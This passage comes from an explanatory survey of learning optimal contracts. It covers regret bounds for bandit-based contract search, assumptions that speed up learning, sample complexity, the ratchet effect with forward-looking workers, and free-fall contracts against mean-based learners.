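This is also the standard bandit rate for a reward that changes gradually with m − 1 variables, so the jumps in profit complicate the algorithm but do not worsen the exponent.

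### Why no algorithm can do better

To prove the matching lower bound, Ai and colleagues construct a family of agents that are hard to tell apart. They start with an agent who has a fine grid of actions, designed so that no contract earns the principal more than 1/2. Each variant is the same agent with the cost of one action reduced by an amount proportional to ε².

Neighbouring actions differ in their outcome probabilities by about ε. The smallest bonus, as given earlier, is the extra cost of an action divided by the extra chance of success, so this cost reduction lowers the payment needed by about ε. The principal's best profit therefore rises by about ε, but only within a small region of contracts. Outside that region, the variant behaves exactly like the original agent.

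The principal has to find the right one of about (1/ε)^(m−1) regions. Even in the right region, the outcome probabilities change by only about ε, so she needs about 1/ε² trials per region to detect the change. The search takes about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds, and she loses about ε per round until it succeeds. Setting T equal to that number of rounds gives regret of order T^(m/(m+1)).

Zhu and colleagues had published a lower bound of T^(1−1/(m+2)), which is higher than Ai and colleagues' upper bound, so the two cannot both be right. Part of the discrepancy arises because the construction in Zhu and colleagues' appendix has *m* outcomes plus a worthless one, which *m* leaves out. If *m* counted all the outcomes, their formula would become T^(m/(m+1)), which is the correct rate.

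But their proof also has a gap when there are more than two outcomes in total. They treat the region where the agent chooses the cheaper action as a box, with separate limits on each payment difference. At the box's lowest corner, the agent loses as much on each of the m − 1 differences as the cheaper action saves him in total. With three outcomes he would lose twice what he saves, so he would choose another action. Ai and colleagues instead define the region by the sum of these losses. Their proof confirms Zhu and colleagues' broader conclusion that the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Dütting and colleagues' 2026 introduction still gives the earlier bounds.

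The difficult cases all involve an agent with many actions. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) obtains regret of order √T for any number of outcomes when a single agent has two actions and the principal knows everything except the agent's cost of effort.

### How many rounds it takes

The next table shows roughly how many rounds it takes to reduce the average regret to 0.1, where 1 is the largest value an outcome can have, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the original example, a regret of 0.1 would be a loss of 10 per project.

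| Outcomes | Against the best linear contract | Against the best contract: Ai and colleagues | Against the best contract: Zhu and colleagues' guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³ | 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 5 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 10³ | 10¹¹ | 10²¹ |

A platform that handled a million tasks a day would need more than 270 years to complete 10¹¹ rounds. Finer categories may allow a better contract, but each added category multiplies the time needed to find it, by a factor of ten in this table.

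A principal with limited time may therefore do better by searching only for the best linear contract. In the case with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, that contract earns 3, compared with 3.5 for the best contract overall. The loss is about 0.07 per round when values are scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1. By the same rough calculation, searching all contracts would take about 2,000 rounds to earn more in total than searching only linear ones. With ten outcomes and the same loss per round, it would take about four trillion rounds.

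The actual numbers would be much larger because of the constants. With five outcomes and ε = 0.1, Ai and colleagues' grid has about 13 million points, so the algorithm would need more than 10⁶ rounds just to try each search once. With two outcomes and a thousand rounds, the grid has only 30 points, but the logarithmic factor in the guarantee is about 19,000. The theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows with the number of outcomes, but the algorithm is not practical for short runs. These are worst-case rates, and a principal can learn faster if she knows more about how the agent's actions affect outcomes.

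### What the result assumes

Ai and colleagues allow any number of actions, even infinitely many, and any mix of agents. They don't assume that outcomes have a natural order or that more effort makes better outcomes more likely. When agents differ, however, the algorithm is compared only with the best single contract. Zhu and colleagues note that a menu of contracts might earn the principal more.

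The principal must also see which outcome occurred, not just her profit. Each search uses the outcome to correct its estimate of the agent's response, and two outcomes with different values can leave her with the same profit after she pays the agent. This requirement is mild because she has to know the outcome anyway to pay the agent.

The stronger assumption is that behaviour stays fixed. The mix of agents must not change over time, and each agent must always respond to a given contract in the same way, whatever has happened before and even when he is indifferent between two actions. This is plausible for a stream of new workers who each do one task, but it fails for an agent who returns every day and realises that working for a bonus of 25 today will stop the principal from offering 40 tomorrow.

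## Assumptions that make the agent's response quicker to learn

Several assumptions let a principal learn the agent's response faster than in the worst case. The simplest is that she knows everything except the agent's cost of work.

### Searching for one unknown cost

Suppose the principal in the original example knows that the agent succeeds 80% of the time if he works and 40% if he shirks, but not what work costs him. She then needs to find only one number, the bonus at which he starts to work.

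She can find it by repeated halving. She offers a bonus for 87 rounds and concludes that the agent worked if he succeeded more than 60% of the time. This conclusion is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value. She tries a lower bonus next if she concludes that he worked, and a higher one if she concludes that he didn't. Starting from a range of 0 to 100, she tests 50, then 25, 12.5, 18.75 and so on. Ten tests take 870 rounds and narrow the range to about 0.1.

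She then knows the threshold lies between 24.90 and 25. Paying slightly too little costs her far more than paying slightly too much, so she should offer a little more than her estimate, such as 25.10 instead of the midpoint, 24.95.

The search costs the principal about 21,750 in lost profit, mostly from testing bonuses slightly too low to make the agent work. An eleventh test would cost another 2,600 if he shirked and save about 0.04 per round if he worked. If he is equally likely to shirk or work, the test is worthwhile only if she expects to hire him for at least 65,000 more rounds.

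Poiani and colleagues extend this search to any number of outcomes. With two actions, the agent's choice depends only on how much more he earns on average by working than by shirking. The principal knows the outcome probabilities, so for each possible cost of work she can compute the cheapest contract that would make the agent work. She tests a contract by counting how often the outcomes that are more likely under work occur. She first tests the contract for the highest cost at which inducing work would be profitable, and if the agent still shirks, she stops and pays nothing. In the example, this contract offers a bonus of 50, since any larger bonus would leave her with less than 40. Once the search ends, she moves the contract slightly towards the outcome values to protect against small errors in the estimated cost.

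The guarantee of order √T covers cases where the actions are hard to tell apart. If work raised the success rate only from 40% to 44%, each test would take 100 times as many rounds. But a wrong action would cost the principal about a tenth as much per round, so the total cost of a test would rise only about tenfold. When the difference in success rates is smaller than about 1/√T, she does best to pay nothing and forgo the small gain from work. In the original example, where the difference is large, her total loss grows only with the square of the logarithm of T.

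### When each agent has a different cost

Halving fails if a new agent with a different cost arrives each round. A success rate of 60% at a bonus of 25 might then mean that half the agents worked, and profit could be highest at almost any bonus.

For two actions, Poiani and colleagues obtain regret of order T^(2/3) even if an adversary picks the costs. Their algorithm runs a bandit search over about T^(1/3) contracts, spaced so that the average payment to a working agent rises by the same amount from one to the next. Equal steps in the incentive to work would not work as well, because a small increase in incentive can require a much larger payment when outcomes barely distinguish the two actions. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better exponent, even if costs are drawn from a fixed, continuous distribution.

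For agents with more than two actions, *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2025) assumes that agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort, and that no narrow range of costs contains too many agents. The principal can then group agents with similar costs. Her profit from a contract is roughly the average of her profits from the groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. She has to learn only these weights, which are far fewer than the possible contracts. This gives regret of order T^(3/4), times a factor that grows with the numbers of actions and outcomes.

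### Linear contracts and the problem of setting a price

Zhu and colleagues proved that, for linear contracts, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3). Other researchers have obtained regret of order √T, which is consistent with this bound because they studied a different kind of agent.

*New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* (Zuo, 2024) shows that choosing a share can be the same problem as choosing a price. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent chooses his chance of success, *a*. If the principal keeps a share *p*, she earns p · a(p) on average, where a(p) is the chance the agent chooses in response. A shop that charges a price *p* earns p · D(p), where D(p) is the chance that a customer buys. Each falling demand curve corresponds to an agent with a particular cost of effort. For instance, if effort costs a²/2, the agent chooses a = 1 − p, which is also the demand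 curve of a shop whose customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton studied the shop's problem in 2003, so their results apply here. Regret must be at least of order √T, and the principal can achieve √(T log T) if profit has a single rounded peak. Near such a peak, a small error in the share reduces profit only slightly. For example, keeping 0.6 instead of the best share, 0.5, reduces profit from 0.25 to 0.24. Over a million rounds, the principal therefore needs to try only about 16 shares, compared with about 100 if profit could jump. Zuo obtains a similar rate for an agent who looks ahead.

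Zhu and colleagues' agent has many separate actions, so profit has many peaks of nearly equal height. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(nT), ignoring logarithms, where *n* is the number of actions and *T* the number of rounds. No algorithm can do better if *n* is between 3 and T^(1/3). Over a million rounds, the formula gives a total regret of about 3,200 for 10 actions and 10,000 for 100. The second figure equals T^(2/3), because 100 is T^(1/3) and the two rates are equal at that number of actions. T^(1/3) actions are therefore enough to produce the higher bound, which Zuo attributes to an agent with exponentially many.

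The algorithm works in stages:

1. It uses repeated halving to find the shares at which average output jumps by more than some amount Δ.
2. It discards shares whose profit is clearly too far below the best to be worth testing again.
3. It halves Δ and repeats the search on the shares that remain.

Earlier pricing methods searched for every jump, which could take a very long time if some were tiny. This algorithm looks for small jumps only among nearly optimal shares, so each extra round of searching costs the principal little.

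The lower bound comes from an agent whose *n* actions are almost equally profitable for the principal. The principal has to test each action about 1/ε² times to find out whether it is better by ε, which takes about n/ε² rounds for all of them. Setting this equal to T gives ε = √(n/T) and a total loss of about √(nT). The actions' success rates must also differ by about ε and fit between 50% and 75%, so the argument works only up to about T^(1/3) actions.

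### Recovering the cost of effort

A principal can use linear contracts to learn enough about the agent to design a better, nonlinear one. Zuo uses the agent's choices to put bounds on his cost of effort. Suppose the agent's average output rises by Δr when the principal raises the agent's share of output from β′ to β. The agent preferred the lower output at β′, so the extra effort must cost him at least β′ · Δr. He preferred the higher output at β, so it costs him at most β · Δr. Adding up these bounds across many shares gives the total cost of each level of effort.

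In the next table, effort *a* produces *a* on average and costs a²/2, so the agent's effort equals his share.

| Agent's share | Average output | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

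With steps of 0.01, the limits on the cost of an effort of 0.5 would be 0.1225 and 0.1275. Because the principal never sees the effort itself, she identifies each level by the share that produces it, and records how often each outcome occurs at that share. Together, the frequencies and cost limits give her the probabilities and approximate costs she needs to compute a contract with Grossman and Hart's method. She then moves this contract slightly towards the outcome values.

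If success and failure are the only outcomes, a linear contract is the best, and here the best share is 0.5. The method is more useful in the earlier case with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. If the principal tests shares in steps of 0.01, average output jumps from 0 to 4 at a share of 0.25 and from 4 to 6 at 0.50. From the second jump, she can infer that the most productive action costs the agent between 0.98 and 1.00 more than the middle one. That action also raises the chance of the best outcome by a third, so a payment of 3 for that outcome is enough to induce it. This contract is the best of any kind, and she can find it without testing any nonlinear contract.

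Zuo's theorem assumes that effort varies smoothly with the share, so it does not cover this case. It also assumes that agents are identical and that pay never falls as the outcome improves. Under these assumptions, finding a contract within ε of the best takes about 1/ε⁶ rounds, however many outcomes there are. The principal tests about 1/*e* shares 1/*e*² times each to estimate costs and probabilities to within *e*. Errors of that size can reduce her profit by about √*e*, so *e* has to be about ε². For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, but the constants in the proof raise the number of rounds to over a trillion.

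The assumption that each level of effort can be induced by some share of output is also important. In the earlier example of the jackpot contract, the agent might have a free gamble that yields 300 one time in five. No share of output would make him choose it, because shirking is also free and produces more on average, so tests of linear contracts would never reveal it. The principal would offer the jackpot expecting to keep 120, but the agent would gamble and she would keep 20. Even when the assumption holds, inducing the highest effort may take a share above 1, which would lose her money during the tests.

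Zuo gives a condition under which the principal's profit never jumps as the contract changes, when agents differ. This relaxes Rogerson's convexity condition by allowing effort to have increasing returns, as long as its marginal cost rises faster. The principal can then search over contracts directly with algorithms for smooth bandit problems, such as zooming.

### Mapping the contracts that induce each action

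If the agent has only a few actions, the principal can learn which contracts induce each one. In the case with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, suppose she pays t₁ for the middle outcome, t₇ for the best and nothing for the worst. The agent takes the free action if t₁ + t₇ is below 2. Above 2, he takes the costliest action if t₇ exceeds t₁ by at least 3, and the middle one otherwise. Two straight lines therefore divide the contracts into three regions. The agent takes the same action throughout each region, so the best contract in each is the cheapest.

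Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Contracts*, give an algorithm that draws this map without knowing the actions or even how many there are:

1. Post a contract many times and estimate the outcome probabilities. If they closely match those seen before, treat the action as the same one. If they match several groups, merge the groups. If they match none, record a new action and start the map again.
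2. For each action, keep an outer region that contains every contract that might induce it, and an inner region of contracts that approximately do.
3. Test the corners of the outer region. If a corner induces the same action, extend the inner region to include it. If not, use repeated halving to find the boundary between the two actions, and cut the outer region there.
4. When the inner and outer regions coincide, solve a linear program for each region. Choose the best contract and move it slightly towards the outcome values.

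The last step is necessary because actions with very similar outcome probabilities look the same to the principal, so the map is only approximate.

With *n* actions and *m* outcomes, the algorithm takes about mⁿ/ε⁴ rounds, times a polynomial in *m*, *n* and the largest permitted payment. The number of rounds therefore grows exponentially with the number of actions rather than the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, mⁿ/ε⁴ is 10⁶ for two actions and 10¹⁴ for ten.

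### Ordered outcomes and diminishing returns

The agent can have infinitely many actions if they are similar enough to one another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, assume that a costlier action is at least as likely to reach any given level of quality. They also assume diminishing returns, so that randomising between a low-cost action and a high-cost one is never better than an available action with the same average cost.

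Their algorithm uses threshold contracts, which pay a fixed sum *r* for any result at or above a chosen level of quality. The agent raises his chance of reaching that level until a further small increase would cost as much as it earns him. The payment therefore equals the marginal cost of success at the success rate the principal observes. For example, if a success rate of *a* costs a²/2, a payment of 0.5 produces a success rate of 50%, where the marginal cost is also 0.5. The principal can trace the whole cost curve for one level of quality by varying the payment, then repeat the process for the other levels.

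The principal learns little from these tests about actions that cost the agent almost nothing, so she computes the best contract from her estimates, moves its payments slightly towards the outcome values and tries it. If she earns much less than she predicted, the agent must have taken an action unlike any in her estimates. She adds that action to her estimates with a cost of zero and computes a new contract. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of these corrections grows only polynomially.

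If payments cannot exceed the value of the best outcome, the guarantee is about m¹¹/ε²⁰ rounds for m outcomes. With ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is 10³¹ rounds, far more than the 10¹¹ in the worst-case calculation without assumptions. The number of rounds therefore need not grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. Old records that show the agent's action would help far more. If the principal also knew the cost of each of *n* actions, about nm/ε⁴ observations would be enough.

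### Which assumptions improve on the general rate

To compare these results, we convert numbers of rounds into regret. A principal who searches for 1/ε^k rounds and then keeps a contract within ε of the best loses about 1/ε^k + εT over T rounds. If she chooses ε to minimize this loss, her regret is of order T^(k/(k+1)). The last column of the table shows how many outcomes are needed for this exponent to be lower than the one in Ai and colleagues' general rate, T^(m/(m+1)).

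| Assumption | Source | Regret | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, one fixed unknown cost | Poiani and colleagues | T^(1/2) | 2 |
| Two actions, costs that vary | Poiani and colleagues | T^(2/3) | 3 |
| Costs per unit of effort spread smoothly | Bernasconi and colleagues | T^(3/4) | 4 |
| Few actions | Bacchiocchi and colleagues | T^(4/5) | 5 |
| Effort that varies smoothly with the share | Zuo | T^(6/7) | 7 |
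| Ordered outcomes, diminishing returns | Chen and colleagues | T^(20/21) | 21 |

The general rate dates from 2026. Some of the assumptions looked more useful before then, when the best general guarantee was worse. Only the first two rows have matching lower bounds, so better algorithms may exist for the others. Poiani and colleagues leave open whether the rate can be independent of the number of outcomes when there are more than two actions.

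All of these results compare the principal's payoff with that of the best contract under some limit on payments. Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2023) prove that, without a limit, no fixed number of rounds is always enough. The best contract may pay a huge sum for a rare outcome, and the principal may learn nothing about the action this contract would induce until she offers that much.

Limiting payments can itself reduce the principal's profit. Suppose a success is worth 100 to her. A free action succeeds half the time, while one that costs the agent 25 always succeeds. One time in a hundred, the costly action produces an outstanding result, which is worth no more than an ordinary success but never follows from the free action. Paying 2,500 for the outstanding result alone would make the agent take the costly action and leave the principal with 75 on average. If she can pay no more than 100,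 the value of a success, she can keep only about 50. Chen and colleagues show that such a limit can cost her up to about half the value of the best outcome, even under their two assumptions.

### Learning from a sample of known agents

*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who has complete information about a sample of agents, including their costs and outcome probabilities. She can calculate how each of them would respond to any contract, but must choose one contract for the whole population. With m possible outcomes, she needs a sample of only about m/ε² agents to find a contract within ε of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is about a thousand agents, compared with 10¹¹ rounds if she saw only outcomes. Most of the difficulty in the worst case therefore comes from learning how a single agent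 responds, rather than from the variety of agents.

The method uses the pseudo-dimension to measure how easily a class of contracts can fit the peculiarities of a sample. A class "shatters" *k* agents if each agent can be assigned a profit target so that, for every subset of these agents, some contract in the class meets the targets for exactly that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of agents the class can shatter. If it is larger, the principal may need a larger sample.

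For linear contracts, the pseudo-dimension is of order log *n*. As the agent's share rises, the principal's profit from an agent with *n* actions jumps fewer than *n* times and falls steadily in between, so it crosses its target at most about 2*n* times. The crossings for *k* agents therefore divide the possible shares into at most about 2*nk* intervals. Shattering the agents requires 2^*k* different results, so *k* is at most about log *n*. For general contracts with capped payments, the pseudo-dimension is about *m* log *n*. If the principal offers a menu, it also grows in proportion to the number of contracts on the menu.

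*Combinatorial Contract Design*, a 2025 survey, refines the result for linear contracts by replacing *n* with the number of shares at which the agent's output changes. This number can be far smaller than *n* when the agent chooses which of many tasks to do, since every combination of tasks counts as an action.

The sample size does not have to depend on either number. Høgsgaard (2026) proves in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* that about log(1/δ)/ε² agents are enough for a principal who accepts a probability δ of failure. Up to a constant, that is the number she would need to estimate the profit from a single share. The proof works because an agent's average output never falls as his share rises, so a limited set of shares can represent all of them.

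The constant is large, however. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the theorem's bound is about three million agents, though Høgsgaard did not try to reduce this figure. A simpler calculation shows that far fewer are enough if the principal considers only the 21 shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. She loses at most 0.05 by rounding the best share up to the next of these, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 5,400 agents are enough to keep the remaining error below 0.05.

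Høgsgaard gives the example of a music platform that tries several revenue shares on a small group of musicians before changing everyone's terms. The platform needs to know how much it would have earned from these musicians under each share, but not what their costs are. It therefore has to observe the same musicians under many different shares, and they must respond to each one as if it were permanent.

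## Agents who anticipate the principal's learning or learn themselves

An agent who works for the same principal repeatedly has a reason to hide how little it takes to motivate him. If he expects good results to bring a lower bonus, he may hold back now to protect his later pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It undermines any learning method that assumes the agent responds only to his current contract.

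### Holding back to keep the bonus high

The agent in the original example works for any bonus of at least 25. Suppose the principal offers 30. He earns 14 on average if he works and 12 if he shirks, so shirking costs him 2. If shirking convinces the principal that 30 is too little and she pays 35 from then on, he gains 4 in every later round. If he values each round at δ times the one before, those gains are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, so he comes out ahead by shirking whenever δ exceeds 1/3.

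The search by repeated halving is especially easy to exploit. The principal tests a bonus of 50, then 25. An honest agent works at both, so all later tests are below 25. An agent who shirks at 25 loses nothing, because he is indifferent between working and shirking at that bonus, and the next test is at 37.50. If he keeps acting as though he needed 45, the principal settles on about 45. He then earns 26 a round instead of 10, and she keeps 44 instead of 60. He also gains during the search, since every test after the second offers him a larger bonus than an honest agent would be offered.

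*The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) cites studies by Mathewson (1931), Roy (1952) and Edwards (1979) that document factory workers restricting output to influence what the firm believes. The problem is acute when a firm installs new equipment, because the firm then has to learn from the results how much to expect of its workers.

### What a principal who cannot commit is able to learn

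If the principal promised never to cut the bonus, the agent would lose the reason to hold back, but she could not use what she learned. Without such a promise, she may be unable to learn anything.

Suppose work is equally likely to cost the agent 10 or 14, and he works only if the bonus is at least 25 in the first case or 35 in the second. At 35 he works in either case, and the principal keeps 52 a round. She could first test a bonus of 25 for long enough to see whether he works. If he cared only about the current bonus, she would keep an average of 45 a round during the test and 56 afterwards, when she could pay each kind of agent just enough to make him work. The test would be worthwhile if the later stage lasted more than 1.75 times as long as the test.

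A low-cost agent who looks ahead will shirk during the test, because working would reduce his later bonus from 35 to 25 and cost him 8 in each later round. If the later stage is *k* times as long as the test, he works in the test only for a bonus of at least 25 + 20*k*. A high-cost agent who is mistaken for a low-cost one loses only 4 a round, so he works in the test for a bonus of at least 35 + 10*k*. If *k* is above 1, any bonus that gets the low-cost agent to work also gets the high-cost agent to work, and the test reveals nothing. Even when *k* is below 1, the test costs the principal more than she gains from the information, so she does better to offer 35 throughout.

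Economists took some time to see how much depends on the principal's ability to commit. Edward Lazear argued in 1986 that strong enough incentives overcome the ratchet effect if the worker is risk neutral. In 1987, Robert Gibbons showed that this argument implicitly assumed long-term commitment, without which the firm cannot get efficient effort from its more productive workers. Laffont and Tirole proved in 1988 that when agents' types form a continuum, a principal who cannot commit cannot in general get every agent to reveal his type. An agent can imitate one whose costs are only slightly higher, which loses him almost nothing today and earns him a rent later.

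A principal who can commit does much better, even if the agent hides both his ability and his effort. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a project that may be good or bad. It can succeed only if it is good and the agent works on it, so each failure makes him more pessimistic. Suppose the project is good with probability 1/2, a round of work on a good project succeeds 40% of the time, and work costs 10. An agent who thought only about the current round would need a bonus for success of 50 at first, 67 after one failure and 94 after two. The principal can sell him the project and commit to buying back a success at prices that rise over time. Some loss remains because agents of low ability usually give up too early. If the agent could hide only his ability or only his effort, the principal would get the first best.

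### A job of unknown difficulty

In models like Laffont and Tirole's, the agent starts out knowing something the principal doesn't. Bhaskar and Mailath show that the ratchet effect arises even without this advantage. In their model, neither the principal nor the agent knows at the start whether the job is easy or hard, and the principal can commit to pay for only one round at a time. The agent is risk averse, and the principal pays him just enough to accept.

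Take the probabilities from one of their numerical examples. An agent who works succeeds 75% of the time if the job is easy and 50% if it is hard. If he shirks, the rates are 50% and 25%. The job is equally likely to be easy or hard. The principal expects the agent to work and revises her beliefs accordingly, but an agent who secretly shirked draws a different conclusion from the same result:

| First result | Principal's estimate that the job is easy | Estimate of an agent who shirked |
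|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 67% |
| Failure | 33% | 40% |

Whatever the result, the agent is now more optimistic than the principal by about 7 percentage points. The principal designs the next contract to be just acceptable to someone with her own beliefs. The agent expects more successes than she does, so the contract gives him a rent. With these probabilities, the rent is 1/15 of the cost of effort. To prevent shirking in the first of two rounds, the principal must therefore make incentives 1/15 stronger than in a single round. The stronger incentives expose the agent to more risk and raise his average pay.

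Bhaskar and Mailath prove that the problem keeps growing as the relationship gets longer, even though the two parties' beliefs move closer together as results accumulate. Stronger incentives in any round make a difference in beliefs more valuable to the agent in that round, so shirking becomes more tempting in the rounds before, and those rounds need stronger incentives too. In the example, the rent grows in proportion to the number of rounds left, and a 16-round job needs first-round incentives twice as strong as a one-round job. If the agent has square-root utility and wages stay positive, the principal must then pay him four times as much for bearing risk.

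The theorem covers any case with two outcomes, and cases with more outcomes if an easier job changes their probabilities in the same way as more effort. In these cases, average pay grows at least linearly with the remaining length of the job, and exponentially if the agent has logarithmic utility. The principal's gain from effort does not grow in this way, so asking for effort in every round is never best in a long enough relationship.

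It is hard to say in which rounds the principal should ask for effort. Bhaskar and Mailath calculated what happens when the agent faces a new principal each round who cares only about that round. If the job is 65% likely to be easy, the first principal asks for effort when the job lasts one, two or four rounds, but not three or five. The agent gains from a difference between his beliefs and a principal's only in rounds when that principal asks for effort, so his temptation to shirk today depends on which later principals will ask for it.

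These results assume that the agent's performance has little effect on his other opportunities. If other employers would pay much more for an agent who looked productive, he would have a reason to work harder, as in Holmström's model of career concerns.

### Reacting slowly

Computer scientists have studied how a principal can learn from a forward-looking agent by waiting before responding to the agent's results. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) consider an agent who knows the principal's algorithm and discounts each later round by a factor γ. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

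Suppose the principal ignores each result for D rounds, and that the agent's payoff in any round lies between 0 and 1. What he does today can then affect only his payoffs from D rounds on, which are worth at most

γᴰ / (1 − γ)

to him now. He will never give up more than this amount today to mislead her. For γ = 0.99, a delay of 922 rounds reduces it to 0.01. In the original example, shirking at a bonus of 30 cost the agent 2 and gained him 4 in every later round. A delay of 29 rounds is enough to make this unprofitable if γ is 0.9, and 528 rounds if γ is 0.99.

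While she waits, the principal can run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the result of its last choice before it makes the next, but this can multiply her regret by D. She can often keep regret lower by planning a batch of trials in advance and looking at the results only when the batch is complete. Haghtalab and colleagues use this idea in several problems, including setting a price for customers with unknown demand, so that delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it. When the principal doesn't know γ, she can run versions with longer and longer delays and combine what they rule out, but delay then multiplies regret again.

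The principal in a Stackelberg game sees what the follower does. Zuo extends the method to linear contracts with hidden effort. The principal tries a list of shares in turn, uses only results that are at least D rounds old, and drops a share once it is clearly worse than another. She also widens her margins of error to allow for manipulation. Zuo assumes that the marginal cost of effort rises at a rate of at least λ, so an agent who departs from his best effort by *d* loses an amount proportional to d². A long enough delay therefore keeps *d* tiny. If profit has a single rounded peak, regret over T rounds is of order

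√(T log T) + log(T / (λ(1 − γ))) · log(T / log T) / log(1/γ)

The first term is the rate for an agent who ignores the future, and the second is the price of his foresight. For a million rounds and λ = 1, ignoring constants, they compare as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Delay in rounds | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 284 | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| 0.99 | 3,200 | 3,700 | 20,500 |
| 0.999 | 34,500 | 3,700 | 232,000 |

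If effort *a* succeeds with probability *a* and costs a²/2, the principal earns 250,000 over the million rounds by offering the best share. The guarantee is therefore useful against an impatient agent but nearly worthless when γ = 0.999. An agent who does not discount can wait out any delay.

### Contracts that tolerate small departures

Delay keeps the agent close to his best response, but not exactly at it. The difference matters when he has only a few actions. In the original example, shirking at a bonus of *b* costs him 0.4(*b* − 25). When *b* is just above 25, this loss is nearly zero, so even a tiny expected future gain can make him shirk.

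Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study what a principal should offer if the agent takes the action that is worst for her among those that earn him less than δ below his best. He may fall short of his best because he misreads the contract or can't calculate his best response exactly. If δ is 2 in the example, she should raise the bonus from 25 to 30, so that shirking earns him 2 less than working and he no longer shirks. She then keeps 56, whereas at 25 she might keep only 30.

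With more outcomes, the principal can again protect a contract by moving it towards the outcome values, this time by giving the agent a fraction √δ of what she would have kept. Let all values lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that he takes an action that would have earned her *x* less under the original contract. His extra pay is then lower by √δ · *x*. He had no reason to prefer this action under the original contract, so taking it under the new one costs him at least √δ · *x*. He tolerates a loss of at most δ, so *x* is at most √δ. Including the fraction she gave away, she loses at most 2√δ − δ. With some agents who have many actions, her loss comes arbitrarily close to this limit, but in the example the limit is 26 and she loses 4.

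A principal who knows the agent's costs and probabilities can compute the best contract that allows for departures from an exact best response by solving about n³ linear programs for *n* actions. The same problem is computationally intractable in general Stackelberg games. If she doesn't know the costs and probabilities, she can run a bandit search over a plain grid of contracts. With *m* outcomes, its regret over *T* rounds relative to that best contract is of order T^(1 − 1/(2m + 2)), up to logarithmic factors. She may lose up to a further 2√δ per round relative to the best contract for an agent who responds exactly.

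The principal's possible loss, 2√δ, is 0.2 if the agent gives up as much as δ = 0.01 to mislead her. δ falls quickly as the delay grows. At γ = 0.99, increasing the delay from 922 to 1,382 rounds reduces δ to 0.0001 and the possible loss to 0.02.

### Agents who learn from past pay

Some agents try actions and repeat whatever has paid best, without looking ahead. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies "mean-based" learners, who almost never take an action that would have earned clearly less in total so far than some other action. Several standard learning algorithms work this way. Such an agent responds to the average of all past contracts instead of the current one, and a principal who knows this can exploit it.

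In their main example, with all amounts multiplied by six, success is worth 6 to the principal. No effort costs nothing and always fails, half effort costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and full effort costs 3 and always succeeds. The best fixed bonus is either 2, which gets half effort, or 4, which gets full effort. Both leave the principal with 2 a round on average. Now suppose she pays very slightly more than 4 for 500 rounds and nothing for the next 500. The next table shows roughly what the agent would have earned in total by always taking each action.

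| After round | Full effort | Half effort | No effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 750 | −250 | 250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When the pay stops, full effort soon falls behind, but half effort has the best record until the very end, so the agent keeps making half effort without pay. The agent ends with nothing, and the principal keeps 2 a round in the first half and 3 in the second, an average of 2.50.

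Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that, among linear contracts, no other sequence earns the principal more in the long run. The agent responds to average pay, so the principal does best to pay early, while he takes his most productive action, then stop paying as he moves to less productive ones. She can find the best free-fall contract by checking each pair of shares at which the agent changes action, one for the start and one for his average share at the end. The result also holds for nonlinear contracts if she only scales all payments up or down together. If she can also change their proportions, other sequences sometimes earn more.

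The trick doesn't help in the original example, because an agent who stops working there does only what he would have done without pay. In other cases, both sides gain. Suppose the agent has four actions that cost him 0, 1, 7 and 23 and produce 0, 10, 20 and 40 on average. The best fixed share is 10%. The agent then takes the action that costs 1 and earns nothing after that cost, while the principal keeps 9. She can instead offer 80% for the first three-quarters of the rounds and nothing after that. The agent takes the action that costs 23 while he is paid, earning 9 a round after costs, and then takes the action that costs 7 for no pay. Averaged over all rounds, he earns 5 and the principal keeps 11. Both do better because the early payments move the agent to much more productive work and leave him part of the gain.

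A more careful learner also checks whether he would have done better by replacing one action with another every time he took it. He would notice that half effort for no pay is always worse than no effort. Against such an agent, no sequence of contracts earns the principal more than the best fixed contract. In the example with four actions, learning this way would earn the agent nothing instead of 5.

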